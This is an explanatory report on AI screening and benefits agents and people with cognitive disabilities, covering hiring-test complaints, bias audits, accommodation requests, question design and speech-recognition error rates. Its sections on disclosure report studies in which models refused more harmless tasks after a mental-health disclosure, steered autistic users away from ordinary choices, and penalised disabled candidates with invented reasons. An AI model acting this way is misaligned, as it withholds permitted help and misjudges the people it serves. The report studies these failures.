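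Pymetrics also stored each applicant's gameplay and reused it for 330 days if the person applied for another job through the platform. If someone played during a bad week after a change of medication, the platform would use that week's reactions in their applications to other employers for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues studied race rather than disability, but found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

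### The complaint about Emotify

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a three-part test called Emotify. Criteria's customer help page, *Emotify*, explains that in the Matching Faces part, applicants must identify the emotion on a face within three seconds, 30 times. In the other two parts, they predict how people will feel in everyday situations and choose the best way to manage an emotion, with up to a minute for each answer.

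The ACLU alleges that Emotify may screen out qualified people with autism and related conditions because it resembles the clinical tests for those conditions. The ACLU argues that, for the same reason, Emotify probably falls under the ban on medical examinations and disability questions before a job offer. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its AI tools for video interviews and test supervision. These are allegations in a request for an investigation, not findings.

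Criteria's published case for the test is product material and does not respond to the complaint. The company recommends Emotify for any role, especially management, sales and customer service. Its *Emotify Information Brief* (2020) cites outside research that links emotional intelligence to job performance in several occupations, including administration. The brief also reports the company's own studies. Among 931 people, those with higher scores were less likely to agree that they experience a lot of conflict at work, a correlation of −0.19. The correlation with difficulty getting through stressful events was −0.12.

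These relationships are weak. Squaring the correlations shows that Emotify scores account for less than 4% of the variation in reported conflict and about 1.4% of the variation in reported stress. Criteria presents the first result more favourably, by saying that people with below-average scores were twice as likely to report conflict. Both outcomes are self-reported, and an autistic employee whose colleagues bully him would also report conflict. An employer would need better evidence before rejecting a bookkeeper, though it might find some in the customer case studies the brief mentions.

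The three-second limit is a separate problem because it combines two features from the garden centre's table, so someone who reads faces accurately but slowly gets a low score for "perceiving emotion".

Criteria considers it a strength that its games do not reveal what they measure, because this makes them harder to fake. It also means that an autistic applicant has no warning that she should ask for a different test before the game starts showing her faces, with a new one every three seconds.

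### Video interviews scored from transcripts

Some AI interview systems score applicants' words but not their faces. The ACLU's complaint against Intuit, a financial software company, and its supplier HireVue concerns a deaf applicant, but the same transcription problem could affect anyone whose speech is hard for software to recognize, including some people with Down syndrome or a brain injury.

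ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* describes HireVue's platform, which asks recorded questions and records the answers. Speech recognition software turns the answers into text, a second AI system interprets the text, and a third scores it against the skills the employer wants. The scoring system receives only the earlier stages' output, so it cannot recover words lost in transcription. The complaint cites research in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average when deaf and hard of hearing people spoke.

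The applicant, whom the complaint calls D.K., is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally for Intuit since late 2019 and had earned a bonus every year. By 2023 she had spent three tax seasons as a lead, answering questions from a team of about 400. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager.

During her first year at Intuit, an automated system had already wrongly reported that she was departing from the scripts for customer calls. The system was failing to recognise her words. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done about the measurement, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to chat. In 2023 she also warned the chair of the company's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

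In June 2024 Intuit invited D.K. to a HireVue interview. The email gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations. She knew whom to ask, and she requested captions typed by a human. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles instead. When she started the interview, she found no subtitle option, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours, mostly on questions about handling staff. She received an automated rejection in August and, in September, feedback advising her to give more concise answers, project confidence and "practice active listening".

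The two alleged failures would reinforce each other. If the captions garbled a question, D.K. might have answered a slightly different one. If the speech recognition then garbled her answer, the software would have scored a muddled reply to the wrong question. Her low score would look the same as that of someone who knew nothing about managing people. Correcting both errors would have required human captions for the questions and an accurate transcript of her answers.

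Intuit and HireVue reject the complaint, which the ACLU of Colorado filed on 19 March 2025 with the state's Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint is "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

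If Friedman is right, the argument about scoring fails, but the claim about captions is unaffected because it doesn't depend on who or what scored the answers. The complaint offers little evidence that AI scored D.K.'s own interview. It relies on the feedback email, which D.K. believed was automated because of its return address and generic wording. Records of how Intuit set up the interview should show which account is correct.

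### CV ranking by language models

Language models make the first step of the check difficult because nobody has written down the features they use. An employer can instead list the model's inputs, such as dates, layout, spelling and hobbies, and remove any that the job does not require before running the model. Awards belong on that list too. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of a CV.

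Presentation can matter even when a CV contains no hint of disability. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's CV in five ways without changing the facts, for example as bullet points, as paragraphs, or as the jumbled text that a bad file conversion produces. Six small open models scored each CV separately. Changing the presentation altered which of two candidates scored higher, or whether they tied, in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model put the stronger candidate first 78% of the time, but its results still changed in 30% of comparisons.

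These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. A fifth of the pairs matched candidates of equal ability, for whom a tiny change in score can flip the result, and larger models may be more consistent. Still, someone whose support worker typed her CV into an old template could lose an interview because of the template.

Having human recruiters screen applications instead would not remove the problem either. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments with matched applications, which found that employers discriminated against disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Employers also cannot rely on telling the model to be fair. Such instructions reduced disability bias in Glazko's experiment, but in other research on bias they only hid it or failed in realistic settings.

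A model can also harm applicants through the comments it writes about them. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.1, to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The researchers created 47 candidate profiles. One had no identity details, and the others described someone who was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, in many cases with a stated gender, nationality or caste. The researchers generated five conversations for each combination of profile, job and model, 2,820 in total, and checked each one for eight kinds of harm.

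| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treating everyone with the same disability as alike |
| Infantilization | Doubting the candidate's competence or independence |
| Technoableism | Presenting technology as the way to fix or overcome a disability |
| Anticipated ableism | Worrying about how clients, parents or others will react |
| Ability saviorism | Offering help that the candidate has not asked for |
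| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate for the disability and not for their work |
| Superhumanization | Crediting the candidate with special powers |
| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate mainly as a contribution to diversity |

The researchers labelled 165 conversations by hand, found that a version of GPT-5 agreed fairly well with their labels, and used it to label the rest. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about the candidate with no identity details. Tokenism, anticipated ableism and inspiration porn were 40 to 58 times as common for disabled candidates. Llama 3.1 generated doubts about the competence of every disabled candidate. Superhumanization was more common for autistic candidates than for the others, as when Gemini 2.5 generated the phrase "someone who writes bug-free code". A manager who believed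 that would be disappointed with an autistic programmer of ordinary ability.

Adding a marginalised gender or caste to the profile raised the last three measures in the table by 10% to 51% on average, compared with 6% for dominant identities such as "man" or "Brahmin". Four widely used tools for detecting toxic text flagged none of the conversations.

The 99.7% figure needs some caution. The prompt listed the disability among a few facts about the candidate, so two imaginary managers were almost certain to discuss it. The measures also count sentences that many readers would find harmless, such as GPT-4.1's remark that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else." The audit measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whom they would have hired. Autism was the only cognitive disability among the three tested, and the models are now old. The finding about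 toxicity filters is more useful to a buyer. If a system writes summaries for recruiters, the employer should read a sample of them, because a standard filter may not catch any of this language.

### Why the usual bias statistics miss disability

Suppliers usually answer questions about bias by comparing groups. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 suggests adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

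The method has problems even when applied to race. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a passing ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined the positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Data on race was missing for about 60% of applicants.

Bias against disabled applicants is much harder to detect, partly because few people applying for any one job disclose a disability. Suppose that 400 people apply, 12 of them say they are disabled, and the system passes 4 of the 12 and half of everyone else. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.67, well below the limit, but with only 12 people a gap that size could easily arise by chance. It scores about 1.1 on the standard significance test, short of the 1.96 threshold. Nearly 40 applicants would have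 to disclose a disability before the same gap counted as significant.

Combining people with different disabilities produces a larger group but can hide a test's effect on people with one of those disabilities. For example, 45 disabled applicants, five of them autistic, might take a test that involves reading faces. All five autistic applicants fail. The other 40 have conditions that don't affect the task, and half of them pass, the same rate as among applicants without disabilities. The pass rate for the whole disabled group is 44%, which is 0.89 of the rate for applicants without disabilities, so the test satisfies the four-fifths rule.

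Employers rarely have the data to separate applicants by type of disability. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) reproduces the disability question that large technology companies ask applicants. The question covers autism, paralysis and asthma together, and the choices are yes, no and "I do not want to answer".

Many applicants have good reason not to answer yes when asked whether they have a disability. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* found that neurodivergent applicants often withhold their condition and look for less direct ways to manage the process. If they answer no, they are counted as non-disabled, so their rejections lower the comparison group's pass rate and make the gap look smaller. Those who disclose may receive an accommodation, and their results then don't show much about how people do on the standard test without one.

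An honest audit can therefore leave a buyer with no information about disability. Criteria reports that an independent audit of its assessments in June 2023 found no practically significant disparate impact by gender, race or a combination of the two, but its summary of the audit does not mention disability. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Law360 that vendors "tend to completely ignore the impacts on disability", more than they do for race, gender or age. Regulators are unlikely to examine those impacts soon. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its field offices to close every disparate impact investigation by 30 September 2025, and it has cut many of the statistician jobs that such cases depend on.

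The feature check works with any number of applicants. An employer that knows of five autistic applicants who failed the screening can examine each result to find which feature caused the rejection.

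## Finding out that someone needs an accommodation

Checking a system's criteria in advance removes the barriers that an employer or agency can foresee. An AI gatekeeper still has to find out that Denise would do better on this call with her sister on the line. It can offer the same options to everyone, wait for a request, or infer the need from how a person behaves.

A general offer demands the least of the person, who doesn't have to disclose anything or know that accommodations exist. Money and Mental Health's *submission to the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2024) draws on a survey of 95 people with mental health problems who had been through British benefit assessments since January 2021. They repeatedly said that the benefits department should offer adjustments routinely, and the charity reports that people often don't know what they can request or how. (It asked respondents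 to describe failures, so their answers can't show how common failures are.)

Human staff often don't ask whether someone needs an adjustment. *Making adjustments?* (2023), a report by the charity CPAG, drew on interviews with 27 people with mental health problems who were claiming universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told staff to ask about adjustments at every opportunity. None of the 27 reported that anyone had expressly asked them, although more than two-thirds had mentioned a mental health problem when they applied. An AI agent could do better, because it can make a scripted offer of adjustments on every call.

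The offer can still fail. "Do you need a reasonable adjustment?" means little to most people, and a long menu of options is hard to remember. Denise says yes to almost anything, so she gets a written copy if the agent asks "Shall I send you this in writing?" but nothing if it asks "Are you happy to carry on?"

Waiting for people to request an accommodation usually leads to one that suits them better, since they tend to know what has worked for them before. It also avoids imposing help on people who don't want it. But it leaves out everyone who doesn't ask, and those who do may not get what they asked for. One of Money and Mental Health's respondents, who took sleeping pills, asked for afternoon assessments by phone. The department agreed to the phone but kept a morning appointment, which the respondent slept through. The department then stopped the payment for non-attendance, and restoring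 it took three weeks and a support worker's help.

Inferring that someone needs an accommodation can help people who would never ask for one, and US employers must occasionally do something similar. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), an employer should bring up accommodation without being asked if it knows that an employee has a disability, has reason to know that the disability is causing problems at work, and has reason to know that it prevents the employee from asking. In one of the guidance's examples, a messenger with an intellectual disability mixes up letters for "R. Miller" and "T. Miller", and his employer asks whether it would help to have the full first names written out. The employer already knows about the disability, so it doesn't have to infer it from his mistakes.

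### Requests in ordinary words

A request doesn't need legal wording. Under the EEOC's guidance, it can be spoken or written, and a relative, friend or health professional can make it. The employer may ask the person to fill in a form, but it can't ignore the original request in the meantime. A gatekeeper should treat all five sentences in the table as requests.

| What the person says or types | What the system should do first |
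|---|---|
| "Can my sister talk for me?" | Arrange a call that the sister can join |
| "Too many words." | Ask again in one short sentence, and keep the rest short |
| "I can't think in the mornings, it's my tablets." | Offer an afternoon call |
| "I'll only forget this." | Send a written summary |
| "I don't do phones." | Offer chat, post or an appointment with a caseworker |

Only the sentence about tablets clearly meets the EEOC's test, because it links the change to a medical condition. Under the guidance, an employee who asks for a new chair because his is uncomfortable, without mentioning a medical reason, doesn't meet it. A gatekeeper should act on all five anyway. Someone might say "too many words" because of an intellectual disability or a bad phone line, and asking a shorter question takes almost no effort in either case. The missing reason matters even less for a British agency,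 which has to plan for disabled claimants before they call.

A request for something expensive, such as a home visit, may justify asking why the person needs it. But the EEOC doesn't let employers who already have enough medical evidence ask for more. Benefits agencies often have that evidence on file, and asking for it again can cause the request to fail. One claimant in CPAG's research wanted a home visit but couldn't afford £25 for a GP's letter. An AI agent should pass such requests to a caseworker and never refuse them itself.

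An AI gatekeeper also has to pass requests on promptly. In another of the EEOC's examples, a wheelchair user asks a supervisor for a wider parking space, and two months later nobody has done anything. The EEOC treats the delay as a refusal, even though the supervisor never refused. A phone agent that replies "I've made a note of that" but stores the note where no caseworker will see it would produce the same result.

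### Why many people never ask

Some people don't disclose a disability because they expect disclosure to hurt them. CPAG found that claimants feared losing their income if they shared information about their health, and some ended up with the wrong work requirements because they withheld it. Others feared a sanction or didn't trust the official. Assuring them that the agent is friendly won't do much to ease these fears, because the agency that runs it still controls their income.

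Other people have no diagnosis to disclose. Autism, mild intellectual disability and early dementia can go unrecognised for years, and some people in a psychotic episode don't believe they are ill. Asking "Do you have a disability?" misses all of them, but they can answer "Would you like the questions in writing?" without knowing why writing helps.

Many also don't know that they are allowed to ask. At the time of CPAG's research, the British government's web page on accessibility had no links to particular benefits and didn't explain how to request an adjustment.

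Even after disclosing their circumstances, many of CPAG's interviewees had to explain them again to each new official, who either hadn't read the file or couldn't find the information in it. In May 2024 Britain's equality regulator, the EHRC, began investigating whether the DWP had failed to make adjustments in health assessments for people with learning disabilities or long-term mental health conditions (*Department for Work and Pensions under investigation*, 2024). The regulator has since given the department its draft findings and received a response, according to *Equality watchdog completes draft report into ‘unlawful acts’ by DWP*.

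### Inferring a diagnosis or reacting to a difficulty

An agency could have software listen for signs of a condition in the many people who don't disclose one, but most of its flags would probably be wrong. Suppose 10,000 people renew their claims and 200 of them have an intellectual disability. The software picks out 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and they are fairly generous to software that has only a short phone call to go on. It correctly flags 160 people and wrongly flags 980, so only about one flag in seven is right. It also misses 40 people, and Denise, with her ready answers, could easily be among them.

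A correct guess also causes problems. The agency would hold health information that the claimant never chose to give, and she might first learn of it from her file. In US hiring, an employer that inferred a diagnosis before making a job offer would obtain information the law forbids it to ask for. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, apply five principles of consent to chatbots that adapt to autistic users: disclosure should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome. A detector violates the first principle because it is designed to identify a disability without the person choosing to disclose it. Wohn and colleagues argue that a model should use only what the user has offered, and warn that this may become harder to guarantee as models get better at drawing inferences.

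The agency can instead respond to the difficulty without trying to identify its cause. If a claimant doesn't answer a question twice in a row, the agent shortens it. If she asks what the call is about, the agent reminds her and offers to send the questions in writing. These responses suit people with dementia, people on a new medication and people with a crying baby. When the agent misjudges, a person who needed no help hears a shorter question, which is a far smaller mistake than giving 980 people a false diagnosis.

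This approach can't help someone who shows no difficulty. Denise's call would sound smooth, so the agency still needs the general offer. The approach can also become a form of diagnosis. If the agency stores every pause and repetition for years, anyone with access to the file could draw conclusions about a claimant's mind. The agent should use these signals during the call, but the agency should not add them to the claimant's profile.

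### What a disclosure does to a model's decisions

An organisation that learns about a disability has to decide whether to tell the model. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* directly tests how disclosure affects models' hiring choices. The researchers asked five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, to choose one of three candidates for a job. They gave the candidates the same name, gender and race, and stated that their qualifications were alike. The candidates differed only in their answer to the question about disability, which was yes, no or "I do not want to answer". The 16 occupations, from cashier to software developer, had similar employment rates for disabled and non-disabled people. The researchers used three wordings of the instruction, put the candidates in random order and collected about 102,000 samples.

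All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, and no occupation showed an even split. Candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability were also chosen less often than those who answered no. Llama and Mistral chose the person who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Mistral's explanation for one choice was that the candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations", although nothing in the profile showed this.

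The design exaggerates the effect, because the model had to choose and had no other basis for its choice. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) gives a better idea of the effect's size when candidates' qualifications also vary. It reports tests of 29 models on 177 occupations. On average, the models trained to follow instructions selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, though some models favoured disabled candidates. Human employers in earlier experiments gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, so hiding the disclosure from the software and showing it to a recruiter could make things worse.

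Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after this later training, which is meant to adapt them to human preferences. The training made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large and added a further penalty for disabled candidates whose profiles listed no work experience. That matters for people with an intellectual disability, many of whom have had little chance to build a work history.

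An employer can avoid most of this by withholding every applicant's answer to the disability question from the model, even when the answer is no. Telling the model to ignore the answer is less reliable. In one experiment that Keita and colleagues cite, such instructions left gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, though the gaps were by race and gender, not disability. The employer should also keep accommodation requests out of the scoring. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that illegally cancels a deaf applicant's interview after she asks for an interpreter, because it assumes she would need one all day at work. A ranking model could similarly lower an applicant's score because of such a request, without anyone noticing.

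### Advice to people who say they are autistic

Wohn and colleagues tested how disclosing a disability affects a model's responses when it only gives information or advice. They used six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had them write everyday dilemmas based on 12 common stereotypes of autistic people. Each dilemma offered two options, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home. The researchers ran each one with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and also with statements that the user did or didn't have the stereotypical trait, collecting 345,000 responses in total.

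Disclosing autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, avoid confrontation, stick with what they knew and stay home from a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when the user didn't. Across all six models, disclosure made that advice about 2.4 times as common.

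The researchers then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One "really appreciated" the caution and didn't want an AI to push her into something that would end in burnout. Another felt affirmed by it. Others found it infantilising, and one was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out. Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some welcomed the caution in one situation and resented it in another. Most would still disclose their autism when asking for relationship advice, partly because the models' answers then became more specific and direct.

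The dilemmas were artificial, the models are now old, and eleven people can't speak for autistic users in general. But the disagreement is still a reason for a gatekeeper to show restraint. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore it or try again, but a claimant can't easily tell that a benefits agent has given her more cautious information than it gives other people. If the agent knew about Denise's disability and discouraged her from taking on more hours, she would probably take that as the agency's view. Disclosure can also lead to refusals. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding a mental health disclosure to a user's profile could make AI agents refuse more tasks, including harmless ones.

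Several of Wohn's participants preferred to describe their traits or needs without using the word "autistic". That gives the model more useful information, but stating a trait, such as "I have poor social skills", still changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations, more than disclosing autism did. Some of that is unsurprising, because the researchers had built the dilemmas around those traits. It still suggests that an agency should give the model instructions about the conversation rather than descriptions of the person. "Ask one question at a time" is safer than "has trouble understanding", and much safer than "has an intellectual disability".

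### A rule for the benefits renewal

Denise's agency could give every claimant short questions, longer pauses and a written summary without asking first, so that its offer can focus on changes that need a choice. A week before the call, the agency sends every claimant a message with four options: a different time, a second person on the call, photos of payslips instead of spoken answers, or a caseworker. To keep the call short, it opens with only one of these options: "You can send photos of your payslips instead of telling me the amounts. Shall I send you the link?" Denise says yes, as she usually does, and this time her answer helps the agency find out about her sixteen hours.

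The agent makes a second offer if any of these things happens:

- The claimant says something like the sentences in the table of requests.
- The same question fails twice, through silence, "don't know" or an answer that doesn't fit.
- An answer conflicts with information the agency already has, such as an employer's wage records.
- The call ends before the last question, or nobody picks up.

The limit of two failures is a guess that the agency should adjust after testing. The second offer proposes one change that fits the difficulty and doesn't mention disability. A claimant who declines can still accept later, and if the change doesn't help, the agent transfers the claimant to a caseworker. Signs of acute distress need a different response, which the section on mental illness covers. If Denise had missed the opening offer, only the conflict with her employer's records would have revealed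 the problem during the call. The agency would have to check those records before the agent calls, not months later.

The agency records what to do next time, such as "Ring after 4 pm. Carol joins the call. Ask for payslips." It adds the date, who asked for the change and whether the claimant received it, but no diagnosis and no guess at one. This entry saves her from asking again, one of the points CPAG's *Universal credit, mental health and reasonable adjustments* tells benefits advisers to check. The agency should use fixed fields for the entry, because it can't easily count free text. When CPAG asked the DWP how many adjustments it had made, the department replied that it would have to read every claimant's file. An MP asked in November 2026 how the department monitors whether jobcentres provide the adjustments they have agreed. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026),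 described staff guidance and a complaints procedure but gave no measures.

The phone agent, the chat agent and any caseworker who contacts Denise can see the entry. Denise can also see, correct or delete it, and Carol can see it if Denise agrees. Medical evidence stays in the claim file, which the AI agent can't access. The software that works out her entitlement receives the figures from her payslips. If she gets three weeks to reply instead of ten days, the software that closes claims receives the later date but not the reason for it.

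## Asking questions and understanding the answers

Even with all these arrangements, the agency could record the wrong income for Denise. Its agent asks "Is your income the same as last time?", and "yes" is the easiest answer. Since about 1980, researchers have studied how the form of a question changes the answers that people with intellectual disability give to human interviewers.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

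Sigelman, Budd and colleagues (1981), in *When in Doubt Say Yes*, interviewed children and adults with intellectual disabilities and included questions designed to detect acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. The usual method is to ask a question and, some time later, its opposite. A person who says yes to both "Are you usually happy?" and "Are you usually sad?" is probably acquiescing. Acquiescence was very common in these interviews, and more common among people with lower IQ scores.

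Many answers to yes-or-no questions are meaningless, but fewer people answer when an interviewer avoids these questions. In a related set of interviews, Sigelman's group counted how often people gave an appropriate answer of any kind. Yes-or-no questions and choices between pictures got appropriate answers most often, followed by either/or questions. Spoken multiple-choice and open questions got them least often.

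Other question formats have their own biases. *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, whose title uses an older term for intellectual disability, describes an experiment that put the same content into yes-or-no, either/or and multiple-choice questions to separate the effect of the format from that of the topic. With either/or questions, people may choose whichever option they heard last, which researchers call recency bias. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reviews research on both biases and on wording that causes trouble, such as negatives, abstract ideas, and questions about time or how often something happens. It also cites evidence that people are more likely to give a biased answer when a question is harder. An agency can reduce this risk for Denise by asking questions that are easier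 for her to answer from memory.

Leading and repeated questions also distort answers. Gisli Gudjonsson, a forensic psychologist, developed a test to measure this for police interviews. The interviewer reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The interviewer then says firmly that the person has made mistakes and asks all 20 again. The "yield" score counts the misleading suggestions the person accepted the first time, and the "shift" score counts the answers that changed after the criticism. Clare and Gudjonsson (1993) gave the test to 20 people with mild intellectual disabilities and 20 people of average ability. Those with intellectual disabilities were more suggestible, mainly because they gave in to more of the leading questions.

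Because this test uses a story, it also tests memory. White and Willner (2005) found that people with intellectual disabilities were less suggestible about an event they had taken part in than about the story. That is a reason to ask Denise about the shifts she worked last week rather than use the form's word, "income".

Some researchers have long objected to treating acquiescence as a trait of people with intellectual disability. *Questioning the answer* describes the work of Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki, who analysed interviews closely and argued that the results may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who answers. Anyone who hears the same question twice may reasonably conclude that their first answer was wrong. A phone agent creates this problem whenever it mishears someone and asks again. The objection is also a reason not to give claimants an acquiescence score, because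 the score would partly measure how the agency asked its questions.

The telephone may make acquiescence worse. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research* cites three sources on this, two of which found more acquiescence by phone than face to face and one of which found no difference. These were surveys of the general population, so the effect on someone like Denise is unknown.

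### Rules for writing the questions

English courts have had to solve a similar problem, because cross-examining lawyers usually ask leading questions. The courts use intermediaries, communication specialists who are often speech and language therapists, to assess vulnerable witnesses before the trial and advise the judge and lawyers on how to question them. The judge can then set ground rules, such as a ban on "tag" questions like "You went home, didn't you?" No intermediary is present when an AI agent questions someone, but the agent's designers can apply the same advice to every script.

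| Rule | Avoid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| One idea at a time | "Have your hours or your pay changed?" | "Which days did you work last week?" |
| A time the person can place | "In the last two quarters" | "Since Christmas" |
| No negatives | "Has nobody moved in?" | "Who lives with you?" |
| No tags | "You're still at the garden centre, aren't you?" | "Where do you work?" |
| Names, not pronouns | "Does he still live there?" | "Where does your brother live?" |

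Most of the better versions are open questions, which people with intellectual disability answer less often. The agent therefore needs something to fall back on:

1. Name the topic, then ask an open question about something recent and concrete.
2. Wait. If no answer comes, offer two choices.
3. Later in the call, offer the same choices in the opposite order. Do this only for answers that affect the payment, because a call twice as long would tire people out.
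4. If the two answers conflict, stop asking and get the information another way.

The agent should say at the start that "I don't know" is a good answer. If it instead adds "or don't you know?" to the end of each question, people who tend to choose the last option will say they don't know. It should also explain that it asks everyone some questions twice, so that a repeated question doesn't sound like a correction.

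A chat window has an advantage here because the choices stay on the screen. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with people with intellectual disability, reworded its questionnaires to remove negatives and technical terms and reduced the answers to "yes", "somewhat" and "no". Researchers printed each answer on a card and showed participants the cards before they began. Buttons in a chat window could serve the same purpose as the cards.

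### Denise's income question, before and after

To answer "Is your income the same as last time?" accurately, Denise has to know what counts as income, remember what she said in a call a year ago, and compare two amounts. She can instead just say yes, as she did in the original call.

In the rewritten call, the agent says, "I want to ask about your job at the garden centre. Which days did you work last week?" Denise is quiet for six seconds and then says, "Monday, Tuesday. Thursday. And Friday." The agent asks how long she worked on Monday, and she says, "Four hours, till dinner." If her other days were the same, she worked sixteen hours, compared with the twelve on her file. She couldn't have answered either question with "yes", and she didn't need to know that anything had changed.

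The agent still checks. A minute later it asks, "In a normal week, do you work three days or four?", and near the end of the call, "Is it four days a week, or three?" If Denise says "four" both times, the agent has good reason to believe her. If she always picks the last option, she says "four" and then "three", and the agent can't rely on either answer.

An agency that can't yet replace its yes-or-no question can at least add a reversed one. The agent asks "Is your pay the same as last summer?" and later "Has your pay gone up since last summer?" Denise says yes to both. The answers can't both be true, but the agent can't tell which is false. It should ask for her payslips. It should not ask a third time or say "But you told me earlier that it was the same", because that is the kind of criticism that made people change their answers in Gudjonsson's test. The agency also shouldn't treat the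 contradiction as a sign of fraud, since an honest claimant with an intellectual disability can easily give contradictory answers.

A reversed question reliably catches people who always say yes or always choose the last option, but it is much less reliable at catching people who guess. Someone who guesses at random between three days and four gives matching answers half the time, and half of those matches are wrong, so one guesser in four gets a wrong answer past the check. A third question would reduce this to one in eight but would put more pressure on everyone else. A payslip is better evidence than any number of questions, so the agent offers to accept one at the start.

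### When the agent interrupts or mishears

The rewritten question won't help Denise if the agent interrupts her during her six-second pause. *Everything Counts* (2025) points out that developers can adjust how long a voice agent waits in silence before it replies. The pressure is always to shorten that wait, because a long one feels awkward to people who answer quickly.

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured this trade-off in Turkish conversations. An agent with a fixed limit had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to keep from interrupting more than 10% of speakers' mid-turn pauses. Half of those pauses lasted half a second or less. A model that also used the speakers' words shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second at the same interruption rate. Denise needs a much longer wait than either. The agency could set a wait of perhaps eight seconds after questions that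 require remembering something, and adjust it after testing. If the wait runs out, the agent could say "Take your time" without repeating the question. In chat, claimants decide when to press send.

Agents also misjudge the small noises people make while listening. In *TurnBench* (2026), an OpenAI detector that uses only sound treated nearly half of noises like "mm-hm" as interruptions. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tests whether agents negotiating prices by phone make a more serious mistake and take a listener's "ok" as acceptance of the price. A benefits agent should never count a "yeah" as the answer to a question it hasn't finished asking.

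In many systems, including the HireVue platform that the ACLU's complaint describes, the language model receives only the transcript that speech recognition software produces. The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words the person said. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for people with aphasia, a difficulty with language caused by brain damage, such as from a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) uses recordings of eight people with dysarthria, which is slurred or imprecise speech caused by damage to the nerves and muscles used in speaking. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and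 Aldarmaki, 2026) tests models on the speech of people who stutter. Dysarthria and stuttering don't affect thinking, but they often accompany a cognitive disability, for example in people with brain injuries or Down syndrome.

| Speech | Systems and date | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | Six commercial services, October 2023 | 12–17% (6–9% without aphasia) |
| Mild dysarthria | Eight commercial services, September 2025 | 1–8% |
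| Moderate dysarthria | The same eight | 18–32% |
| Severe dysarthria | The same eight | 52–69% |
| Stuttering | 11 open models, published 2026 | 14–73% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different recordings and cleaned the transcripts differently. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research on aphasia that found an average error rate of 38%, more than twice the worst figure in the first row. The services that Mei and colleagues tested may also have improved in the three years since.

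An average error rate doesn't reliably predict how well the software will understand one caller. Among people with aphasia, the error rate was 13% for those who speak fluently and 21% for those who struggle to produce words. With severe dysarthria, the software got about 10% of utterances completely right and 28% completely wrong. Alsayegh and Masood left out utterances of fewer than three words, so their figures don't cover answers like "yes", "no" or "sixteen", which make up much of a benefits call.

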